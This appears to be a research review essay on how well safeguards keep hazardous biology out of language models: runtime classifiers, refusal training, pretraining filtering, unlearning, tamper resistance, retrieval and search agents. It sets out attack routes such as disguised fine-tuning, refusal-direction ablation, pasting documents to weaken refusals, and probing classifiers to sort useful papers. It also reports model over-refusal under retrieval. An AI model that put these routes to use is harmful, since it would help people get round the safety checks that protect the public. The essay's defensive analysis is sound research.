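Runtime classifiers check a model's answers rather than its fine-tuning data. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) concluded that a simple output filter would have stopped their fine-tuning attacks on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More elaborate attacks, including those by Halawi and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues, produce answers that output filters miss.

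Fine-tuning probably makes a classifier's task harder than a prompt jailbreak does. It can store the instruction to disguise an answer in the model's weights instead of the prompt, so the instruction never appears in the text that an exchange classifier checks. It also trains the model to answer in the disguised form, so the model may lose less of its ability than Cunningham and colleagues measured under prompt attacks.

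Probes on the model's activations may help, since they don't depend on how the text looks. Egler and colleagues cite work by Youstra that uses them to detect coded fine-tuning attacks. But fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, so a provider would need to check that a probe trained on the original model still works on each customer's copy. The attacks above targeted GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifiers on newer models would work.

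### What knowledge removal adds

If the developer filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, the customer has to train that knowledge back in as well as undo the refusals. That means finding the documents, turning them into training examples, paying for the training, and getting a file of pathogen research past the provider's screening.

A body of specialist knowledge is harder to hide in a large file than ten examples that change a model's disposition. The next section covers experiments on open weights that measure how much text is needed to teach such knowledge. Disguising the text would make it harder to recognise, but the model would then have to learn the subject in that form, and a large volume of unreadable data is itself suspicious.

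Removal could also make audits easier. The provider can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about the filtered subject and compare their scores. A sharp rise would show that the customer had taught the model the subject, even if it had never given a harmful answer. An attacker might still hide the new knowledge behind a trigger, which this test could miss, as other fixed tests could.

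Unlearning offers less protection than filtering. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly erased knowledge by training on other facts, so a customer may not need the dangerous documents. As Li and colleagues suggest, the provider can apply unlearning again after the customer's training, which it can't do once the weights are public. The customer can't train the model after that, and can attack it only through prompts. However, the provider would have to repeat the procedure for every job, and it could erase things that a legitimate biology company had paid to teach the model.

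The case for knowledge removal in this setting is inferred from experiments in which researchers had the model's weights. Restoring the knowledge through a hosted service should be at least as hard, because someone with the weights can train on any data a hosted customer could upload and can also choose the training method. The experiments don't measure how often a provider's screening would catch that data. An attacker who already has documents containing the removed knowledge may prefer to paste them into a prompt, which requires no training.

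### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that have run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can start new jobs, and they will lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

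OpenAI also lists only the older GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, while it recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement for many of its retiring models. OpenAI doesn't give misuse as a reason for the closure in its timeline, but the closure removes this route to its newer models.

Google is extending its fine-tuning service to newer models, but not to its strongest. It made supervised fine-tuning generally available for several Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google also released four larger or newer models in the Gemini 4 series in October and November, but the notes from August to 23 November announce no fine-tuning for any of them.

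Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku model, according to AWS documentation. Researchers were already attacking Claude 3 Haiku in early 2025. AWS also fine-tunes open-weight models. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, several Qwen models and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Screening and audits offer little protection with open-weight models, because an attacker can download the same weights and train them without a provider's oversight.

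## Stolen or published weights

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, including any probe on the model's own activations. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists moderation, monitoring and access controls among the measures that stop applying once weights are public. The developer also can't patch or recall copies people have already made.

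An attacker who has the weights can directly alter the effects of refusal training. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that removed refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning or by cutting out a small part of the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Simple attacks that involve no training, including refusal-direction ablation, raised the success rate on harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

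Knowledge removal is therefore the only one of the three safeguards that can still offer protection. How much it protects depends on how much text and computing an attacker needs to teach the model the missing knowledge.

### Safeguards added to a finished model

Most attempts at tamper resistance start from a model that has already learned the hazardous subject. The usual baseline is RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 64.9%, recovering about 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

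Tamirisa and colleagues propose a method called TAR, which rehearses such attacks during training. At each step it applies a simulated fine-tuning attack to the current weights θ, measures how well the attacked model predicts hazardous text, and adjusts θ so that the attacked model does worse. Training minimises

L = λ₁·E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ)

where the average E runs over a set of simulated attacks. L_resist is low when the attacked model remains maximally uncertain about the next word of hazardous text, L_retain keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original, and the two constants λ set the balance. Across 26 test attacks, TAR held average accuracy on the biology questions to 35.2%. It also lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a model that people are supposed to want to use.

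Qi and colleagues then repeated some of the original attacks on TAR with the official code and found that changing the random seed could make the defence fail. They found the same with RepNoise, whose inventors had reported that it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Shuffling the training data and running the attack five times produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the settings. An average over attacks is a poor measure of protection here, because an attacker can run several and keep the best result.

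Qi and colleagues point to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes as an example of a more modest claim. One such rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks. Results on tamper resistance are best read the same way, as applying only to particular attacks of a particular length.

### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the knowledge out of the training data, have run the longest attacks so far. The first stage of their filter uses little computing and flags documents that contain specialist terms. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 papers on biothreat proxy subjects, and the team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The second stage is a small classifier that rechecks the flagged documents and was trained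 on about 198,000 labelled examples. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the model.

The stricter version uses only the list and discards a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents covered proxy subjects. The milder version adds the second stage only during a shorter final phase of training.

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more scientific papers, reference articles and instructions. The strict filter lowered accuracy on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio from 43.20% to 34.68%. On the cloze version, which does not show the answer options together, accuracy fell from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is chance level. The average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.05% to 55.53%.

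O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. They fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 papers about biothreat proxy subjects, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. No attack in the ten earlier studies they list for comparison ran for more than 3,000 steps. They ran their attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training small adapters. The conditions favoured the attacker because the papers included those Li and colleagues had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. Even so, the filtered models resisted the attack better than the circuit-broken ones, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training.

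In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models with the same settings, but on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change. Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology can't have taught the circuit-broken model much specialist virology, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights. An attacker facing only circuit breaking would therefore need no hazardous documents to remove it, and a company fine-tuning the model on its own files could remove it by accident.

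The filtered models did worse against attacks on their activations. The attacker leaves the weights alone and searches for a change to these internal values that raises the model's score across many questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version, probably because the models learned tricks for choosing among options, as with few-shot prompts.

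Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to these activation attacks, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. But the Wikipedia result suggests that someone with the weights could quickly remove the circuit breaking, leaving only the filtering to overcome.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biothreat papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. Under fine-tuning attacks, the misinformed models seemed to learn slightly more slowly when tested with multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary. The team found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

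How well filtering works also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, not only on how long the attack lasts. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues attacked 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models were only slightly harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, probably because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or comply with bad requests and can learn to do so from almost anything. Removal can keep a model from knowing specialist virology, but it probably can't stop an attacker who alters the weights from making the model cooperate.

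### Filtering by the token

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, and their results suggest that the stray medical sentences a document filter leaves behind matter a great deal. They estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one thirtieth of the filtered model's compute under document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth under token filtering. The fraction shrank as model size increased for both methods.

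The 7,000-fold figure compares two models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure the effort an attack would take. An attacker starts with a model already trained on English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, and needs to add only the missing knowledge.

Rathi and Radford measured the attack separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with unwanted tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many tokens to get there as a model treated with RMU. A model that could see the unwanted tokens but received no training signal from them needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. These margins are useful but far smaller than 7,000.

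The RMU model started with by far the worst predictions on medical text, but this deficit disappeared almost immediately. The filtered models started closer to normal and improved more gradually. A developer who tested only the unmodified models would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ask whether the documents that a filter throws away can be put to use. They filter the corpus, train on what remains, and at every 50th step also train the model to be worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, ordinary steps and suppression steps change the weights θ by

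ordinary step: θ ← θ − η·∇L(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c·η·∇L(medical text)

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts the next token), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of an ordinary step. The constant c sets the strength of suppression and was 3 for the largest model. The extra steps add about 2% to the computing for pretraining, and the optimiser needs noticeably more memory because it has to keep separate running statistics for the two kinds of step.

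Glarou and Jaggi use the same attack as Rathi and Radford, and again measure how many PubMed tokens it takes to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The table below gives the results for their largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. The two middle columns show the loss on the correct answers to test questions before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model, so a high number in the biology column indicates unwanted damage.

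| Safeguard | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression required about 20 times as much fine-tuning text as filtering alone. Its advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million. RMU showed no such growth and stayed close to filtering alone at every size.

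The RMU row isn't comparable with Rathi and Radford's figures. They tested RMU as an alternative to filtering, and it resisted less than either kind of filter. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so the row shows how much resistance RMU adds to filtering, which is about 50%. The two teams' results also differ on token filtering. Undoing it took nearly nine times as much text as undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. One probable reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was far more aggressive. It removed 20% of all tokens and caught 99% of medical documents in tests, which left less for a token filter to improve on.

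At 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised the advantage over filtering from 13.5 to 16 times, but did more damage to biology performance. Pre-attack scores were again a poor guide to resistance. In one comparison at 113 million parameters, sharing the optimiser's statistics between the two kinds of step raised the model's loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47, yet the attacker needed almost the same amount of text either way.

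Glarou and Jaggi don't know why suppression during pretraining slows an attacker down. The model may have less medical knowledge left, or it may have organised what it knows in a way that makes medicine slower to learn. They pretrained each model only once, so chance could also explain part of the differences. The advantage over token filtering may not last under a longer attack. When they continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, the suppressed and token-filtered models answered medical questions about equally well.

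### How filtering can survive 305 million tokens and fall to 100,000

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi report that 0.10 million undid it, which is two or three steps of training. Taken at face value, the two results differ by a factor of 3,000. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Biothreat experiment | Medicine experiment |
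|---|---|---|
| Sign of a successful attack | More correct answers on WMDP-Bio | Same loss on PubMed papers as the unfiltered model |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining text | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Subject removed | Narrow, specialist biology | All of medicine |
| Filter | Term list, about 8% of documents dropped | Classifier, 20% of tokens dropped |
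| Attack text | 24,453 papers on the removed subject | PubMed papers in general |
| Attack length | 305 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens to success |

The way success was measured probably explains most of this. Loss on a paper is an average over every token in it, and most of those tokens are ordinary English, statistics, headings and citations. Filtering had raised the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on PubMed papers by only 0.21, so the filtered model gave the correct next token about 19% less probability than the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model also received no extra training on PubMed papers. An attacked model can therefore match the unfiltered model's loss by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine.

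Glarou and Jaggi's own results are evidence for this. They tested their 521-million-parameter models on medical questions at the point where each attacked model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed papers. The filtered model was 1.37 worse than the unfiltered model on the questions before the attack, and 1.54 worse at the point of supposed recovery. Some of that increase may be a side effect of training on articles and then testing with questions, since general questions also got slightly harder, but the fine-tuning clearly hadn't restored the medical knowledge. The suppressed model improved on the questions, from 5.33 worse to 2.32 worse, but was also far from recovered.

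On one measure, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering. The models of O'Brien and colleagues might also have failed quickly on that measure, but nobody seems to have tested this. An attacker who wants answers cares about something closer to the questions, so the larger number is more relevant.

I would still not rely on it heavily. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model was weak, so the attack had less than nine percentage points of lost accuracy to restore on the robust questions. A large modern model has much more specialist ability to lose and may also learn faster from each paper. O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined adversary could achieve, and the history of TAR and RepNoise is a reason to take that warning seriously. The medicine experiments also give no sign that plain filtering is harder to undo in larger models. The number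 of tokens needed to undo it fell slightly, from 0.13 million in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest.

### The attacker's budget

O'Brien and colleagues' full attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. Pretraining one of the models had taken about 15,600 GPU-hours on slightly older hardware. If a GPU-hour costs as much as $10, the attack cost $340. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so running the attack with the same text on a model 100 times larger would cost about $34,000. That is a lot of money for a lone amateur, but an organisation could easily afford it.

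O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost. Resistance to even 10,000 steps therefore provides little protection.

The text is harder to obtain. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and evaluations. An attacker seeking only biology text would pay less, because that sum also covers test questions, chemistry and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the text would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. Even $20,000 is about 60 times the $340 for computing.

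Most of the work in building the dataset is deciding which papers to include. The papers are publicly available through PubMed, and experts chose the 24,453 that went in. Hazardous material might be harder to collect than this proxy, since some of it is unpublished and much of it is scattered. But the sorting should take less work as language models get better at it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the success of the attack.

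Suppression during pretraining raises the number of training tokens about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, but even the larger figure is small. Glarou and Jaggi also describe their absolute figures as small. The biothreat papers average about 6,200 tokens each, so this is an increase from 16 papers to about 335. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved in pretraining, one processor could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 335 papers in less than half a minute.

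Knowledge removal therefore protects mainly against novices, who lack the documents or can't tell which ones matter.

### Would removal stop a thief?

To steal and use the weights of a frontier model, an attacker has to break into a well-funded company's systems, copy a very large file unnoticed, and have enough hardware to run the model. An attacker who can do all that can also run the fine-tuning in the experiments above, at any of the lengths tested, and can probably find a biologist to choose the papers. I see little reason to think that filtering or suppression during pretraining would stop such an attacker for more than a few weeks.

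An organisation with its own biologists has less to gain from a stolen model's knowledge of biology. The greater worry may be that it sells or publishes the weights, which would then reach people with far less money and expertise. Removal could still keep the knowledge from them, unless the thief has restored it first.

Someone who steals a model that contains dangerous knowledge doesn't need to restore that knowledge. Mythos 5 appears to be such a model, and its refusals could presumably be removed as easily as those of other models. Such a model is protected from misuse by thieves only by the security around its weights, which isn't one of the three safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic activated its Safety Level 3 protocols for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons.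 Those protocols cover theft of the weights as well as misuse through prompts. The tampering experiments don't test how well such security works, and if it fails, refusal training provides no backup.

### Publishing the weights on purpose

Attackers can download an open-weight model without stealing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the gap is still about that size, an attacker blocked by a hosted model's classifiers can wait a year and download a model of similar ability. In that case, the classifiers on the best hosted models delay attackers, and the length of the delay depends on which models other developers release and whether they filter the training data.

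Filtering the training data takes little computing, but a developer must do it before pretraining. If it discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, it can train again from the start, decide not to publish the weights, or use unlearning, which the attacks above undo quickly.

To inform that decision, a developer can first attack its own model. It fine-tunes a copy as a capable adversary would and measures how dangerous the result is, so it doesn't have to trust claims about how many steps a safeguard survives. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported extensive attacks of this kind in 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the report didn't say how many examples or steps were used. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how hard the testers tried. The lesson of Qi and colleagues also applies here, since a test that runs each attack once can miss what a second run would find.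 Attackers will also keep improving their methods after release, when the developer can no longer change the copies they hold.

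## Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Knowledge removal forces an attacker who has the weights to gather documents and train the model on them. Someone who already has the right document can paste it into the prompt instead of training on it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies knowledge in much the same way. A company connects a model to a fixed collection of documents, and software finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

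### Why even perfect removal is not enough

Language models can pick up a new fact or task from the prompt alone, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Shumailov and colleagues build their argument on it. Let M be the original model, X the forbidden knowledge, and M′ a model that has lost it. They argue that an attacker can write a prompt for which

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

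so the altered model, given the right text, behaves like the original. Better unlearning doesn't help. The best it could achieve is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forbidden documents, and such a model can still read.

In the paper's tiger example, a user restores the deleted concept by defining a tiger as a big, striped cat. The developer can't delete "big" or "striped" without also losing the concept of a zebra. In biology, the equivalent would be deleting the genetics and cell biology that vaccine research also needs.

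The user can also avoid the forbidden word. In another example, the developer has removed every use of the word "bomb", and the user describes a bomb's properties under a different name. The model can then reason from the chemistry the developer left in so that it could help with school essays.

The attack would be harder for much of hazardous biology than these examples suggest. A user can restore the concept of a tiger with a one-sentence definition. But the result of a particular virology experiment is known from observation, and a model can't reliably deduce it from general biology, so the user has to supply it. The argument by Shumailov and colleagues shows that removal can't be sufficient, but they ran no experiments, so it doesn't show how much text an attacker would need.

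### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the case where the user supplies the whole answer. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biothreat proxy papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the questions, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

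The filtered model scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test and slightly below the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may draw on both the prompt and the weights, which would explain the remaining gap. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract in the prompt contained it.

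The test made retrieval as easy as possible by always supplying the right abstract, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory beside it. Finding one sentence in an abstract is also much easier than combining a dozen papers into a plan, and gaps in a model's background knowledge would probably matter more when combining papers. The results show that a filtered model can read specialist biology, but not how well it can use it. Someone who has the abstract can also read it without a model, so the model may add little help.

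### How suppression blocks supplied text

A model can still process new text on the removed subject after filtering, but circuit breaking disrupts that processing. Its adapters respond to the subject of the text regardless of its source, so both a pasted abstract and a recalled fact can trigger them.

Several unlearning methods have the same effect. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, on models that had learned profiles of invented authors. They unlearned 5% of the profiles, then asked about the forgotten authors with the answer included in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, the smaller of their two models, the methods lowered the score by 15.5% to 100%. RMU was one of three that brought it nearly to zero. When given the answer and asked how one author wrote about his native Kuwait, the RMU model produced a string of repeated syllables.

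Most of these methods penalise the model for reproducing the text it is meant to forget. Peng and colleagues think the penalty spreads through the model's internal representations and damages its ability to read the text as well as to recall it. UNDIAL, which preserved reading best, instead trains the model toward altered answers, but it was less effective than RMU at making the model forget.

The cruder methods resist supplied text because they damage other abilities as well as memory. A perfectly unlearned model could use the passage without difficulty. These results point against Shumailov and colleagues' expectation that imperfect unlearning would make the problem of supplied text worse.

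Peng and colleagues treat the damage as a fault, because they have in mind copyrighted or personal material that a user may legitimately paste back in. Their remedy adds a third term to the usual two, so that training minimises

J = −λ₁·L_forget + λ₂·L_retain + λ₃·C

L_forget is the loss on the facts to be forgotten, which training increases because of the minus sign, and L_retain is the loss on everything else. C measures how far the model's answers depart from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. The three constants λ weight these terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the RMU models had scored below 0.05 when the prompt supplied the answer. Adding C raised this to 0.99 on Gemma-2B-IT and 0.97 on the larger Qwen3-8B. Across the three modified methods, recall without the passage changed by only two or three percentage points on average.

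A developer can therefore choose whether an unlearned model may use supplied text. For weapons knowledge, the developer would presumably leave the extra term out, which would make the model somewhat less useful to honest users. For example, a model that breaks down when it reads virology can't summarise a paper for a virologist.

Suppression may also fail if the attacker rewrites the passage until it no longer resembles the text the adapters learned to scramble. The open-book test used the original abstracts, so it doesn't show whether rewriting works. Because ordinary fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, the protection is most useful on a hosted model that customers can't train. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

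### Refusals when the answer is already in the prompt

Supplying text ought to change only what the model knows, not its willingness to help. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each model received every question four times: with no document, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles. When given documents, the model was instructed to answer only from them. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained at least a specific part of the harmful answer.

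| Model | No document | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The average rose from 17% with no document to 66% with the answer supplied. Part of this increase comes from new knowledge, because a model can't give an answer it doesn't know. The second column is the better guide to refusal training. All five models answered more than 80% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document, so they could read well enough. Most of their failures on the harmful questions were therefore presumably refusals or evasions. If so, Llama and Phi withheld the answer more than half the time, and Ministral less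 than a tenth of the time.

The low figures for unrelated articles are weak evidence of safety because many of the refusals cited missing information. This is expected when a model has to answer from articles about birds and gardens. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should count these refusals separately from those based on harm, since they disappear once the user supplies the right page.

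The increase was largest for technical subjects, including explosives and chemical and radiological weapons. Only Qwen showed such an increase for biological weapons, but the test had just five questions on them. The models were also small, and each answered the questions only once. The test left out commercial models because the questions would have breached their providers' terms of service, so it gives little idea of how well the best-trained refusals would hold up.

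A document can also weaken refusals without containing the answer. With no documents in the prompt, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. When the prompt included related articles, it replied that they didn't contain the information and then listed steps from its own memory. Harmless documents on a topic can therefore lead a model to reveal hazardous knowledge it still has, though a filtered model would have much less to reveal.

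It is unclear how common this is. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that even one retrieved document could significantly change a model's safety behaviour, and that more text made harmful answers more likely, although nearly all the documents were safe. In RAG-Safety-Bench, related articles clearly raised the rate of harmful replies only for Qwen, and unrelated ones lowered it for every model, so length alone can't be the cause. The instruction to answer only from the documents may explain some of the difference, since it discourages a model from using its memory.

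Supplied text can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that do this because the passages retrieved for the question are harmful.

### What a runtime classifier can catch

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter content during use, no matter what they have removed from the weights. A runtime classifier is well placed to do this because it can check the pasted passage before the model answers, then check the answer. In an ordinary jailbreak, the hazardous detail may appear only in the answer, but here the attacker has to include it in the prompt.

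Disguising the passage makes the model's task harder as well as the classifier's. For example, an attacker can scatter the passage through a long document and ask the model to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model starts to reply, because the reassembled fragments tend to look like the codes their classifiers already learn to block.

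A plain passage can be harder to judge, because much of the relevant text is published science and the same abstract may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker. A classifier that blocks every such abstract would obstruct a lot of work in biology, while one that blocks only when the question is clearly harmful may miss an attacker who just asks for a summary. The attacker can also spread the work over several conversations, none of which looks dangerous alone.

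General-purpose classifiers differ in what they flag as harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three of them on the replies in their experiment. Of the 100 replies to the biological weapons questions, LlamaGuard flagged 4, ShieldGemma 17 and WildGuard 21.

Extra text can also change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) had five open-weight models classify 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached. The passages were benign, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average they changed in 10.9% of cases, with rates ranging from 3% to 24% across the models. Of those changes, 72% were from right to wrong. When the models judged answers instead of questions, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases.

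One passage caused most of the trouble, and further passages added little. Prompts that took the added context into account helped only slightly, as did more reasoning. She and colleagues measured distraction by harmless text, which is a different problem from recognising a hazardous passage. Their classifiers were also general-purpose models, so the rates may not carry over to a specialised system like Anthropic's. The bounty tests of that system didn't measure how well its classifiers handle documents supplied by the attacker.

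A provider could reduce the distraction by checking the question both with and without the documents. Checking the question alone is not enough, because "explain the third paragraph" looks harmless without the paragraph. Running both checks is easier with a fixed document store, where the software can track which text came from the user and which came from the store. In a pasted prompt, that boundary may be unclear. The operator of a fixed store can also screen its documents in advance.

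Shumailov and colleagues warn that a refusal can also reveal which recipes are useful for harm. Someone with no expertise could submit a pile of papers one at a time and keep those that the classifier blocks. That would help with the sorting that makes a fine-tuning dataset expensive, although a provider should easily notice a long run of blocked prompts from one account.

### Knowledge stores for vetted users

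The weakness of filtering in the open-book test could be useful to a provider that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider train a single filtered model and keep dual-use documents in a separate database. The model could search the database only when answering trusted users, and would otherwise rely on its own limited knowledge.

The alternative is to keep the knowledge in the weights and lift the classifier's blocks for approved users, as Anthropic does for vetted security professionals. Anyone who jailbreaks the public service can then reach everything stored in the weights. If the provider keeps the knowledge in a separate store instead, an ordinary user who jailbreaks the model can extract little of it. The provider can also add or withdraw a document without retraining and record which passages each user receives.

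Such a store would work poorly with circuit breaking, which would also stop vetted users from using the documents. Filtering would work better, and unlearning with the extra term that Peng and colleagues propose might too, because both leave the model able to use documents in its prompt. If the model already exists, unlearning would be cheaper than filtering. But if unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, a customer who can fine-tune the model may recover it without the store.

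Restricting the document store to vetted users doesn't stop ordinary users from pasting in public papers, so the provider would still need a classifier for those users. The restriction protects best when the documents are hard to obtain or when their value lies in how they were selected. That selection also makes the store a target for theft. A thief with a vetted user's account could request passages one by one, rebuild the collection and use it to train an open-weight model. Limits on how much each account can retrieve would slow this down. If the model itself has open weights, the provider can't control which documents it is given, because anyone who runs it can attach any documents they like.

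The provider also has to decide what belongs in the store. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers a starting point. Its test includes a category of prompts that models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers, and 144 prompts on related harmless biology that they should always answer. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten major developers. Refusal rates on the first category differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious models. Developers that disagree this much about what to refuse would probably also disagree about which documents to restrict, and an attacker can choose the most permissive service.

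## Agents that search for the missing knowledge

A search agent finds passages that a user would otherwise have to find and paste into a prompt. It consists of a language model, a search engine, a tool that opens web pages, and software that keeps calling the model until the task is done. The user states a goal and doesn't need to know which papers exist, what terms specialists use, or which result matters. Deep-research products such as Google's Gemini Deep Research turn one request into many searches and a long report.

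When an agent searches for missing knowledge, the safeguards have to handle its plan, queries, retrieved web pages and drafts, as well as the user's question and the final answer. Hazardous text can also arrive in a tool result, which neither the user nor the model wrote. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that a model's safety training doesn't fully carry over when it runs as an agent. Most of the defences it reviewed act before the model processes its input, and few check the output.

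### One research task, step by step

Suppose a provider takes the medicine-filtered model that described bone cysts as bacteria, adds refusal training and a classifier meant to block medical questions, and runs it as a search agent. A user then asks it for a report on how surgeons treat bone cysts.

The agent first plans by dividing the request into smaller questions. The full request is present at this stage, so refusal training and an input classifier have a good chance of recognising it. Knowledge removal also has some effect, because the model may mistakenly plan to look up antibiotics, but it will probably correct the mistake after opening the first page.

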